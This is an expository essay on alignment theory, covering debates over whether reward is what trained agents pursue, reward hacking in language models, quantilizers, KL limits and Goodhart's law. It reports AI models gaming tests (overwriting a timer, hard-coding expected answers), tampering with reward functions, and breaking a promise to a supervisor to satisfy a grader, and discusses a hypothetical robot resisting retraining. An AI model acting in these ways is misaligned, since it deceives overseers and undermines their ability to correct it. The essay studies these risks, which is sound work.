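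How much this matters depends on the kind of error. Turner's students both value something close to what a teacher would want, while Shah's AI values the wrong object. Turner gives a good reason to expect errors like the students' to be tolerable, but his definition of a value does not make an AI any less likely to value the wrong object.

### What selects the plans

Shah's broader reply was that any useful AI system must produce strongly selected plans, because good plans for difficult tasks are rare. One must then show what the plans were selected for. Turner had pointed out that a realistic agent compares only a few plans, not all possible ones. Shah answered that this alone provides no safety, because those few plans are not drawn at random.

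Suppose one plan in a million would exploit an error in the agent's judgment. The chance of finding such a plan is five in a million among five random plans and about 63% among a million, and a search through every plan is certain to find one. These numbers illustrate Turner's argument. But suppose training has made the agent ten thousand times more likely to think of exploitative plans, because some of them earned high rewards. Most of the selection then took place during training. One in a hundred of the plans the agent thinks of is now exploitative, so it has about a 5% chance of considering one even if it still considers only five plans.

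Shah considered several ways to make the few plans safe. The agent could stay close to plans that people have tried before, which he thought would help until people wanted it to do something really new. It could choose from a safe set, but someone would have to define the set. It could choose by its values, but then the trainer must have given it the right ones. If nothing had strongly selected the plans, the agent would probably not be very capable. He also imagined a third child, who values doing challenging things that require hard work. This child enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades, without ever trying to fool anyone.

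Turner objected that Shah was demanding a guarantee for one design and not for the other. Designers who succeed in making an agent care about diamonds get diamonds, while those who succeed in making it care about a grader's evaluations get an agent that exploits the grader. Another participant in the discussion added that a grader-optimizer needs both the right motivation and a grader that no plan can exploit, whereas an agent with values of its own needs only the right motivation.

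Shah replied that both problems come from a deeper one: people find it hard to evaluate an AI's plans accurately. A trainer who can't do this will sometimes reward bad plans and instil the wrong values, and a trainer who can already has a good grader. The other participant agreed that neither approach was obviously better, though he still found values more promising. Shah called his own argument loose and conceded that an evaluation method 80% of the way to perfect might be good enough for instilling values, while a grader-optimizer would need one more than 99% of the way there.

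The dispute seems to me to depend on that last possibility. A trainer only has to judge the plans the system produces during training, while the grader in an argmax design has to judge every possible plan. Most of the plans produced in training will not be attempts to deceive anyone, at least early on. If values form early and from ordinary cases, the trainer's task is much easier, but if they keep changing while the system gets better at finding the trainer's mistakes, that advantage shrinks. Neither side had experiments that could settle which happens.

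### Trained systems that do search

Some trained systems do plan by searching for a high score. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, uses a neural network to estimate who is likely to win from a position, then improves the estimate by exploring possible continuations. A later program, MuZero, also learns its own model of the game, including the rewards, and searches through that model's predictions. The writer known as Gwern argued that reward is plainly the target in such systems. With enough search, AlphaZero's choices approach perfect play despite errors in the network's estimates. It will give up pieces or territory if this makes victory more likely, even though capturing pieces usually goes along with winning.

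Turner denied that this makes reward AlphaZero's target. The search relies on values that the network learned from past rewards, so the system might be pursuing something that accompanied them, such as winning. He said he would agree with Gwern if AlphaZero's play depended mostly on searching on the reward itself. Pursuing reward and pursuing a win are hard to tell apart in a board game, because no move changes the reward without changing who wins. AlphaZero's behaviour is therefore poor evidence about whether an agent that could interfere with its own reward signal would do so. AlphaZero does show that training can produce a system that searches widely for high-scoring plans, which the argument about edge instantiation requires.

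Gwern also questioned whether Turner could save his claim by restricting it to model-free training. Suppose there are two levers and only the left one gives a reward. A simple network that receives no input learns to pull the left lever, and it keeps doing so if the reward moves to the right lever after training ends. Now suppose the same algorithm trains a recurrent network, which has a memory and sees the rewards it has received, in an environment where the reward sometimes moves between levers. After perhaps five failures, this network switches levers without any change to its weights. The training algorithm was model-free in both cases, but the second network has learned to follow the reward.

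The example shows that model-free training can produce reward-following systems. This does not contradict Turner, who claims only that it need not. Whether a network follows reward depends on what it can observe and on whether following reward was useful in its training environments. An AI coding agent that reads its test results while it works is in some ways closer to the second network than to the first.

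### Cheating on the task and seeking the reward

By 2025 language models were often cheating on programming tasks, and many people took this as proof that Turner had been wrong. He replied in *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, published by 20 December 2025. He argued that "reward hacking", the usual name for this cheating, covers two kinds of behaviour. Specification gaming means scoring well by an unintended route, for example by writing a test's expected answers into a program instead of making the program work. Reward optimization means pursuing the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the code that calculates it, or by searching for the input that a particular reward model scores highest.

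Turner said the behavior people had observed was almost all specification gaming, which his 2022 essay had not been about. As evidence, he cited an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude in stages toward changing its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials. He acknowledged that this tests only for tampering, and that nobody had a reliable way to detect an agent that chooses its actions for the sake of reward without tampering. A model that mentions reward in its written reasoning may value reward, or it may be using the word loosely, imitating what it has read about AI, or treating reward as a means to something else.

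The line between the two is not always clear. One commenter recalled a model that was told to make a function run faster and overwrote the timer to report zero. Another regarded the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera, which would make overwriting it specification gaming. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* makes a different distinction, between behaviour that training reinforced because the reward was badly specified and cheating on the task described in the model's instructions.

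Commenters on the LessWrong copy of Turner's essay also asked whether the distinction matters in practice, since a model in use usually has no reward signal to overwrite, and a system that cheats may therefore behave like one that values reward for itself. Someone replied that developers who expect true reward optimizers should work harder to secure the reward function, and that the signal may still exist in use if models keep learning after release. Another commenter thought that OpenAI's o3 model in some sense wanted to solve the task, where the task was closer to what earns reward than to what people intend. That commenter saw no evidence of a pure reward optimizer, but expected the weaker tendency to make reinforcement learning dangerous for similar reasons.

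Turner's distinction defends his 2022 essay against a misreading, but what it can establish beyond that is seriously limited, because an argument about flawed objectives requires only a system that is good at finding unintended ways to score well. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning makes this behaviour more common in reasoning models.

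### What Turner now concedes, and what he predicts

Turner considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. He had argued that an agent would learn to value other things before it had any idea what reward was, so training would have no thoughts about reward to strengthen. That may be true of a robot that starts from nothing, and it seems true of children, who love their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system. But a language model has read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. It may also have picked up the idea from stories and essays that clever AIs always try to get more reward, and come to behave that way itself. And Turner now thinks that someone who wanted a language model to prioritize reward could easily make it do so, perhaps just by telling it to.

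He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not spontaneously turn a system into a reward optimizer, and he set out what would prove him wrong. A published result would have to show a system choosing reward without task completion over task completion without reward, more than 70% of the time and across varied tasks. The behaviour must come from standard training, without instructions or demonstrations that favour reward. The system must also try to influence the reward signal, by tampering with it or by deceiving whatever assigns it. His second prediction is harder to refute, because the result would also need evidence that the system was not merely imitating stereotypes about AI. Repeating the result with a model trained on no text about AI would be sufficient evidence.

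Neither prediction appears to have failed as of early December 2026, but one study comes close to contradicting him. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested versions of o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy learned that the automatic grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for a programming task.

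In a version from late in training, the copy that had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task broke the promise 87% of the time, and the copy that had learned that it rewards honesty did so 9% of the time. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Because the copies differed only in what the documents had taught them, the model's beliefs about the grader must have caused much of the difference in behaviour.

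This does not meet Turner's conditions. The model broke its promise in order to finish the task, so it did not choose reward over a finished task, and it did not interfere with the grader. Højmark and colleagues also count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for itself or as a means to something else. One of their examples comes closer to Turner's conditions. A user asked for a random odd number, a stray block of text indicated that a grader was rewarding even ones, and the model gave an even number. But they selected that transcript for display, and the model did not interfere with the grader there either.

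The study counts against a reassuring reading of the 2022 essay, on which reward shapes a network but has little to do with what the network aims at. In this training run, the model's beliefs about its grader increasingly influenced what it did. Turner can reply that his theory now allows for this, since o3 knew what a grader was from the beginning. But then the theory no longer gives much reason to expect reward-seeking to be rare in language models, the systems that most people in the dispute worry about.

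### Bad values without maximization

Turner wrote that if a superintelligent agent cares mainly about something irrelevant, such as paperclips, and not about people, then people will die. He has never claimed that trained systems will be safe. In *Inner and outer alignment*, he advises researchers to study how training shapes what a network cares about instead of looking for an objective that would be safe to maximize. He thinks this research problem is easier, but a trainer who reinforces the wrong tendencies can still produce a dangerous agent.

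An agent of this kind could also resist correction. The rubbish-collecting robot leaves its reward button alone because pressing it would change what the robot values. Turner's collaborator Quintin Pope remarked that the robot would probably still want control of the button, to stop others from changing its values in ways it would not endorse. This might do little harm if the robot's values were good, but if they were bad, its owners would need the button to retrain it, and the robot would have a reason to stop them.

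## The case for measuring and limiting optimization strength

Yudkowsky and Turner disagree about what kind of agent training will produce. A third group treats optimization strength as a quantity that designers can measure and, within limits, choose. On this view, the theory of argmax agents correctly describes one end of a scale, and designers need to know how far toward that end a particular system can safely go.

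### The best program for a given machine

AI theorists had a way of dropping unlimited computing power without giving up the idea of an optimum well before the current debate. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, compared two standards. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it has observed. If V is the expected utility of a way of behaving f, this agent behaves according to

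f_opt = argmax V(f), over all possible ways of behaving f

Outside trivial environments no program can do this, because working out the best action takes time. Shannon's perfect chess program, for example, might take 10^50 times too long over a move and would lose on the clock. Russell and Subramanian therefore proposed bounded optimality, which means choosing the best program l that a particular machine M can run:

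l_opt = argmax V(l running on M), over all programs l that M can run

A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs. At least one of them has the best expected result under tournament rules, so some program always meets the standard of doing at least as well as any other program the computer can hold.

Their main example is a machine that sorts mail and jams if it hasn't dealt with one letter before the next arrives. Suppose it has three methods of reading an address, which take two, five and seven seconds and are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 on average. If letters arrive every six seconds, the best program uses only the five-second method, because the most accurate one would jam the machine.

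Limits sometimes change the answer more drastically. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, although both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. When unlimited players play a fixed number of rounds, betrayal is the only equilibrium. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman showing that a mostly cooperative equilibrium exists if the players are simple programs with little enough memory relative to the number of rounds.

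Russell and Subramanian also suspected, but did not prove, that designs meeting an unlimited standard make poor starting points for bounded-optimal ones. If they are right, that weakens MIRI's case for first solving problems as if computing power were unlimited. Their own standard accounts for limited computing power, but it still contains an argmax, over programs instead of actions, and the designer still has to supply the utility function. If that function is a flawed proxy and the machine can run a program that exploits the flaw, that program may be the bounded-optimal one.

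In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) build the limit into the choice itself. Their decision-maker has a habitual way of behaving and incurs a cost for departing from it. They assume that the cost of bringing about an event depends only on its probability, that the costs of successive steps add up, and that rarer events cost more. These assumptions make the cost proportional to the negative logarithm of the probability. Maximizing expected utility minus this cost gives the λ formula, with λ now measuring the decision-maker's resources. An antelope that sees a predator has no time to compare every escape route, so its λ is low and it runs more or less as it usually does.

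On this reading, λ is low because computation is scarce, and it will rise as computation gets cheaper, whether or not anyone wants it to. A low λ is a safety measure only if developers set it through a training penalty, because it then stays fixed until someone changes it. Ortega and Braun's theory also measures resource use in terms of information, which is a loose guide to computing time. For example, the factors of a large number take few digits to write down but may take years to find.

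### Why "good enough" is not much of a limit

The simplest way to restrain an agent is to have it stop at a result that is good enough. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing. Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) describes an agent that values paperclips and has a target of nine. Once it is 90% sure that it has made ten, it is content and doesn't make more or keep recounting them.

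A satisficer's threshold excludes weak plans but not extreme ones. Flooding the workshop fills the cauldron at least as reliably as pouring in four buckets, so a satisficer that accepts the four-bucket plan accepts flooding too. Which plan it carries out depends on how it searches for plans, which the definition of a satisficer doesn't specify.

The satisficing rule also permits an agent to build a maximizer and hand its task to it, because an agent that maximizes expected utility will usually do well enough to pass the threshold. Yudkowsky reports that in simplified models of agents that design their successors, theorists can prove that a satisficer may build another satisficer, with some surprising caveats, but it may equally build something else. Armstrong makes a stronger claim in his title, that satisficers have a reason to become maximizers. Whether they do depends on how one defines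 satisficers and on what else they care about, such as effort.

*Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* describes agents that try to make the expected value of some variable equal a target, rather than pass a threshold. Such an agent has no reason to overshoot the target on average. This is a weak restriction on its own, though, because an agent with a target of ten paperclips could meet it by taking a one-in-a-million chance of making ten million and otherwise making none.

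### Quantilizers

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced the quantilizer, a design by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher there, that restricts extreme plans directly. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by proxy score and keeps the top-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of the base distribution's total probability. It then picks one of them at random, in proportion to their original probabilities. With q = 1, it imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it approaches an argmax over the actions that the base distribution could produce.

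Taylor proved that the expected harm from a quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected harm from the base distribution. The proof is short. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The kept actions had a total probability of q, and their new probabilities must add up to one, so each becomes 1/q times as likely as before. The rest drop to zero, and an action on the boundary may be kept in part. Therefore Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action. If c(a) is the harm done by a, and is never negative, then

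Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a)

Suppose a disaster counts as a harm of 1 and nothing else counts as harm. If the base distribution leads to disaster once in 10,000 decisions, its expected harm is 0.0001, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has an expected harm of at most 0.01. It reaches this level only if all the disastrous actions rank in the top 1% by proxy score. An argmax over the same actions could cause a disaster every time. The quantilizer's bound holds even if the designer doesn't know which actions are disastrous or why the proxy scores them highly. However, the bound weakens as q shrinks, and at q = 0.0001 it allows a disaster on every decision.

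A KL penalty applies to an average over actions, so an agent can still make one very unlikely action much more likely, while a quantilizer limits every action's increase in probability to the same factor. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can raise a one-in-a-million action to at most one in 10,000, and its KL divergence from its base distribution is at most ln 100, or about 4.6. Another agent with a divergence of 4.6 could give that action a probability of 38% if the action's proxy score were high enough.

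A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* considered Taylor's second theorem more important than the general idea of staying close to a safe policy. Under that theorem, no method gives a better guarantee than quantilization when designers know only a limit on the harm's average under the base distribution. The commenter also described a simpler method that is nearly as good, which is to draw n actions from the base distribution and take the one with the highest score. Since an action must be drawn to be chosen, its chance of being chosen is at most n times its base probability. The best of 100 samples therefore has the same bound on harm as a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

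This method needs 100 samples for every decision. A network trained to quantilize by itself would need less compute, but one participant in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, called how to train one an open problem.

### Choosing q

Someone still has to choose q, and in the three-output example this matters as much as the choice of λ. The proxy ranks the rare bad output first, the best output second and the mediocre one last. With q = 0.51, a quantilizer keeps only the first two, and its average true value is 0.88, slightly higher than any value of λ achieves. With q = 0.1 the average is 0.80, and with q = 0.02 or below the quantilizer keeps only the bad output, so the average is 0.40.

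Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, proposed setting q from the measured reliability of the proxy. Taylor had already proved a simpler version. Let k be the average amount by which the proxy overrates actions under the base distribution, counting underrated actions as zero. The quantilizer's average true value is then at least its average proxy score minus k/q. In the example, the proxy overrates only the bad output, scoring it 0.64 when its true value is 0.40. That output comes up 2% of the time, so k is 0.24 × 0.02, or 0.0048. The guarantee is highest at q = 0.51, which happens to be where the true value is highest too. Any estimate of k between 0.0004 and about 0.07 would give the same q. So it is possible to choose a good q by checking only ordinary outputs, without knowing how the true value behaves under strong optimization.

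The checks are easy here because the bad output appears once in fifty, so a few hundred samples would contain several examples. If it appeared once in a million, the same number of samples would probably contain none, and a designer who took k to be zero would conclude that any amount of optimization was safe. It is safer to use an upper limit on k, as Gillen does. Three hundred checks without a disaster support an upper limit of only about 1% on its frequency (at 95% confidence), and with that limit q = 0.01 guarantees nothing. Justifying the earlier figure of 0.0001 would take about 30,000 checks without a disaster.

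Gillen agreed with a commenter on his essay that this approach limits but doesn't remove the damage from a flawed proxy. He has since said that most of what he wrote before mid-2023 doesn't represent his current views about how difficult alignment is.

### When the guarantee fails

The proof assumed that c is never negative, so no action can be much better than its proxy score suggests. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, dropped this assumption. Suppose half the actions in the base distribution do some unmeasured good and half do an equal amount of unmeasured harm. The average unmeasured effect is zero, so the base distribution looks harmless, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might keep only the harmful half. Carey proved that if the unmeasured effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only pure imitation has any guarantee. If the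 harm has a limit and the good does not, the best guarantee always comes from imitation or full optimization, not from anything in between.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, using recordings of human players as the base distribution. In one, a one-legged robot should hop forward, but the proxy rewards it for leaning forward, so an agent trained to maximize the proxy leans until it falls over. In all three tasks, the maximizing agents got high proxy scores but poor true scores, and the quantilizers got better true scores. The strictest quantilizer also did clearly better than plain imitation in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, driving a car up a hill and playing pinball. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, and because the networks only approximated a true quantilizer, the pinball result does not contradict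 the theorem. Still, the experiments are stronger evidence against maximizing than for quantilizing.

A more serious problem is repetition. MIRI acknowledged that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. An agent that quantilizes each step of a plan can make a two-step sequence 1/q² times as likely as it was under the base distribution, and a sequence of t steps 1/q^t times as likely. If q = 0.01 and the base probability of harm is 0.0001, the bound on that probability reaches 1 after two steps and no longer gives any protection. Each step can look like something a person would do even though nobody would carry out the whole plan. Designers can avoid this by ranking whole plans and choosing once, but then they need a reliable base distribution over whole plans. An agent that makes a new plan every day also faces the same problem again over a longer period.

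Quantilizers handle delegation better than satisficers do. If the base distribution assigns a probability of one in a million to building a maximizer, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will build one with a probability of at most one in 10,000 per choice. The risk is this low only if delegation is rare in the base distribution, and it might not be if the distribution is based on imitating software engineers, who routinely write and run optimizers.

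Yudkowsky's other objection is that a mild system can contain a part that optimizes strongly. An agent may choose mildly among the plans it considers, while one of the algorithms that suggests those plans minimizes its own use of disk space. If flooding the workshop happens to take less space to describe, that algorithm will suggest flooding. Taylor's theorem doesn't cover this case, because the suggestions are the base distribution and the theorem takes the base distribution as given. The example shows that limiting the final choice is not enough to limit the system. It is only an illustration, though, and the idea that training tends to produce such parts is a conjecture.

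### A base policy learned from people

A base policy that imitates trustworthy people may still act in ways that none of them would. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, proved that this can make a KL limit ineffective. Their theorem is about an ideal imitator, which predicts people's actions by weighing all computable hypotheses about them, much as AIXI weighs hypotheses about its environment.

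For any hypothesis about how the people behave, a second hypothesis makes identical predictions until some event that has never happened before, and from then on predicts actions that earn nearly the highest possible reward. Past data can't distinguish the two, so the second is less likely only because its program is longer. If the extra part takes 20 bits, the second hypothesis gets about a millionth of the weight of the first. An agent with a KL allowance of about 14 can then wait for the event and switch to maximizing reward for good. The total KL stays at about 14 however long the agent goes on acting.

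The extra program is short if the event, the reward and a target level of success are all simple to describe. As training data grows, fewer simple events remain that have never happened, but Cohen and colleagues proved that they run out extraordinarily slowly. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Their proof is about KL limits, although they call quantilization closely related. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would raise the probability of the one-in-a-million behaviour to no more than one in 10,000, so a moderate q gives some protection that an equal KL allowance does not. But the quantilizer's bound is a multiple of the harm the imitator would do. The people might never cause a disaster while the imitator would cause one in 10,000 decisions. A designer who relied on the people's record would then conclude that there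 was no risk, although the bound at q = 0.01 allows a disaster in one decision out of a hundred.

No real language model is an ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Mixtral, an open language model. They trained agents to play a teacher in a written conversation while Mixtral wrote the student's replies. A second model rewarded the agents according to how positive each reply sounded. Each agent had a KL limit of either 10 or 20 for the whole conversation. With a limit of 20, the agents learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. Each empty reply counted as neutral and earned half a point, and a conversation had room for a great many of them. Most of the KL divergence came in the first few turns, because once a conversation has gone silent, Mixtral itself predicts more silence.

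With an allowance of 10, the agents moved partway toward silence. If an agent always behaves in a certain way and doing so uses up an allowance of 10, the probability of that behaviour under Mixtral is about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with nothing. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated Mixtral's own teacher above the agents with an allowance of 20 in 89% of cases, and above those with an allowance of 10 in 85%.

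The only harm in the experiment is bad teaching. Cohen and colleagues say that current systems are too weak to show the theorem's failure exactly, and silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, so one step of their argument remains untested. The experiment does support the rest of the argument, which is that the imitator assigns some probability to a simple, inhuman behavior, and an optimizer can find that behavior and make the agent stick to it. It also shows that developers should monitor the total KL divergence over a conversation. The average per token, or short piece of text, is misleading because agents with the same total allowance were silent at least as often in longer conversations.

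Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps every hypothesis about how people act that is still reasonably plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three hypotheses give an action probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. The resulting probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. As long as the true description of the people is among the plausible hypotheses, a KL limit relative to this imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the people. The requests for help become rare over time. Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator or a good approximation to it.

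### Losing to an unlimited competitor

Any limit that works also sacrifices some performance. MIRI expected quantilizers to lose some of the benefits of very capable AI along with some of the risks, and Cohen and colleagues write that their method could outperform humans without reaching the best possible performance. A developer who accepts no limit might therefore build a stronger system and outcompete those who do. A commenter on Gillen's essay pointed out that even a developer who starts with a limit will be tempted to loosen it, because each small increase in optimization brings a gain and does little visible harm until one goes too far. Gillen replied that a q derived from the proxy's reliability should be less tempting to adjust than one picked by hand.

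Turner doubts that unlimited optimization is much of an advantage. An argmax agent wastes computation finding plans that exploit errors in its own evaluation, and then needs more computation to defend itself against them. An agent that never looks for such plans can spend that computation on its task. Russell and Subramanian's work partly supports him, since the best program for a real machine need not resemble an argmax over actions.

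His reply is convincing when the errors hurt the competitor. In the three-output example, the unlimited system gets a true value of 0.40 and the quantilizer gets 0.88, so a customer would choose the quantilizer. His reply is weaker when the score is exact, as in chess, where more search generally means better play. It is weakest when the errors hurt somebody else. In an example from the abstract of Taylor's paper, which MIRI quotes, an AI makes money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. Its owner may earn more than a more cautious trader, while everyone else bears the loss.

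Neither the worry about competition nor Turner's reply has been proven, and the answer probably differs from one market to another. Where unlimited optimization does give a competitive advantage, a developer can't keep a strict limit for long if its competitors don't. The commenter on Gillen's essay concluded that developers would also need some way to agree on how much optimization to allow.

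## How much optimization it takes before a flawed objective fails

If the failures Yudkowsky describes come only from the assumption of argmax, a flawed proxy should do little harm until optimization becomes extreme. In the three-output example, the true value began to fall at a moderate λ, but Gans had chosen the outputs to produce that result. In general, how much optimization it takes before a proxy fails depends on its errors, especially how often very large ones occur and whether they fall mostly on bad outputs.

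### Choosing the best of n

The simplest way to optimize a language model against a proxy is to keep the best-scoring of n candidate outputs from its base policy, which needs no training. If no two scores tie, the KL divergence from the base policy is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This is about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 12.8 for n = 1,000,000.

Suppose each candidate's score is its true value plus an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation one. On average, half of any score is then true value and half is error. The highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates has an expected score of 4.6 and an expected true value of 2.3. For the highest-scoring of 1,000,000, these figures are 6.9 and 3.4. The expected gap between the winner's score and its true value grows with the number of candidates, which is an example of the optimizer's curse. But the winner's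 expected true value also keeps rising, however many candidates there are, so more optimization always helps with errors like these.

The result changes if large errors are more common. In the last column of the table, the error follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom instead of a normal distribution. Both are bell-shaped, but the t distribution produces extreme values far more often.

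| n | KL from base policy | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, Student's t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.77 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.29 | 0.35 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 3.44 | 0.03 |

The Student's t error has three times the variance of the normal one, but the extra variance doesn't explain why the true value collapses. A normal error with the same variance as the Student's t would still leave an expected true value of 2.4 at n = 1,000,000.

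If true value and error are both normally distributed, a score of 10 most likely consists of about 5 points of each, because one value of 10 is far rarer than two values of 5. With the Student's t error, a score of 10 more likely comes from a single huge error, and the expected true value is only about 0.4. At a score of 100, the expected true value is about 0.04, and the best of a million candidates typically scores more than 100.

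A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. The normal distribution is light-tailed, and the exponential distribution lies on the boundary. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyzes a case where the error is exponentially distributed and true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. As optimization increases, the true value rises at first and then stays level, because an exponential error that has passed some threshold exceeds it by the same average amount however high the threshold is. If the error instead follows a power law, which has a heavy tail, the true value rises and then falls back to where it started.

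Optimizing a flawed objective to the limit is not enough to cause a Goodhart failure. None occurs if the errors are independent and normal, but with Student's t errors the decline begins before n = 100.

### What a KL limit cannot stop

Developers often rely on a KL penalty to limit the effect of the proxy's errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty may fail when those errors have heavy tails. Some policies then have an arbitrarily high average proxy score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy, while their true value is no better than the base policy's.

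The proof builds such a policy from rare, enormous scores. For a high score t, the policy produces scores above t with probability c/t, which raises the average score by at least about c. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of how much more often these scores now occur. With the Student's t error from the table, producing scores above 1,000 one time in a thousand raises the average by about 1.5, with a KL divergence of about 0.013. Producing scores above a million one time in a million raises the average by the same amount, with a KL divergence of about 0.00003. If the tail were exponential, the logarithm would grow in proportion to t, so the KL divergence would not shrink as t increased.

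Kwa and colleagues also proved that weakening the KL penalty makes the true value of the best policy grow without limit if the true value has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it.

Some other restrictions work better under heavy tails, including best-of-n selection and quantilizers, which both limit how much any output's probability can increase. Rényi divergence is a family of measures that can penalize large increases in probability more severely than KL does. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that limiting Rényi divergence keeps the expected reward finite where a KL limit does not. The proof covers tails heavier than exponential but lighter than a power law, so it would not apply to the error in the table.

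The theorem about KL penalties proves that bad policies exist but doesn't prove that training finds them, so Kwa and colleagues checked whether real reward models have heavy tails. They used two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized, to score 30,000 strings of random tokens and 16,000 responses written by a Llama chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed. One test on random tokens was ambiguous, but random tokens don't closely resemble what a language model writes.

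They also searched directly for inputs that one of the models scored much too highly. A policy that used the best of these inputs 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of more than 13, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. The proof requires far higher scores at a much lower KL divergence. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible inputs, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

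### When bad outputs have the largest errors

Light tails guarantee a good result only if the errors are also independent of the true value, and real errors probably aren't. For example, a reward model that gives higher scores to confident writing will overrate confident nonsense more than it overrates a confident correct answer.

Kwa and colleagues give a simple counterexample. True values follow a normal distribution. Outputs within one standard deviation of the average have normally distributed errors with a variance of 4, and all other outputs have no error. The proxy is therefore right on average at every true value. But as the score grows, it becomes overwhelmingly likely that a high-scoring output comes from this middle range and has a large error. The expected true value then approaches one standard deviation above the average, not the average itself as Kwa and colleagues state, because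 outputs at the top of the range need the smallest errors to reach a high score. In either case, further optimization stops helping, whereas the expected true value would keep rising if the errors were normal and independent of true value.

The outcome is worse if the proxy's errors vary most for bad outputs. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Whether or Where?* that, with normally distributed errors, extreme optimization selects outputs from the quality level where the errors vary most. If that level is below average, the selected output is worse than one chosen at random. In their simulations, this could happen with 512 or fewer candidates. In one failing case the proxy had a ranking accuracy of 83%, which would look respectable in an ordinary evaluation.

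El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the expected true value falls without limit. The proxy's errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality, but their tails are heavier for worse outputs. A designer who checked the average and variance at each level would find nothing wrong.

Dependence between the true value and the proxy's error does not always cause failure. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies the case where the two are jointly normal and may be correlated. Optimization keeps raising the true value whatever the correlation, as long as the true value varies more than the error, although the proxy becomes less and less informative about differences among the top candidates.

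El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation system whose users grow addicted to what it shows them. The designers' measure underestimated how addictive the content was, but its correlation with user satisfaction was 0.8 across 100,000 settings of the system. The highest true score among these settings was 56,539, but the setting that scored highest on the designers' measure had a true score of 986. Computers routinely search through 100,000 options, so a failure this large does not require anything like argmax over all possible plans.

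### Locating the turning point

Maier, Maier and David (2025) sort these outcomes into regimes in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. In the benign regime, optimizing the proxy remains useful. In the weak regime, the correlation between proxy and true value among top-scoring options falls to zero, and further optimization achieves nothing. In the strong regime, the correlation becomes negative and further optimization does harm. They call the strong regime catastrophic if the expected true value falls without limit. Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic" for a much milder outcome, in which the system is no better than its base policy.

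Maier and colleagues argue that designers cannot know in advance which regime they are in. To find out, designers would need to know the tail of the error (the proxy minus the true goal), and nobody can write down the true goal. Maier and colleagues consider the strong regime a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the proxy omits so much that the error can grow in many directions. They conclude that developers need to limit optimization.

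The first step of this argument is sound, and Gui and colleagues give it a precise form. Suppose a proxy is reliable except in the top 0.01% of its scores. When the highest-scoring of 100 candidates is selected, the defect can change the average true value by at most 1% of its possible range. With 10,000 candidates, it can change it by up to 63%. A test with 100 candidates could easily miss the defect, and no finite test can rule out failure with more candidates. The usual evaluations of reward models are even less informative because they average over all scores, whereas the highest-scoring of just 64 candidates comes from the top 1% about half the time.

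The argument that this failure happens by default is weaker. Nobody has shown that errors in many directions add up to a heavy tail, or that they are largest on bad outputs. Gui and colleagues looked for the failure in public data on 65 combinations of task and reward model, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and instruction following. The data contained 32 answers to each question, which a computer could mark as right or wrong. Failures at the top of the ranking were rare, and all were in programming.

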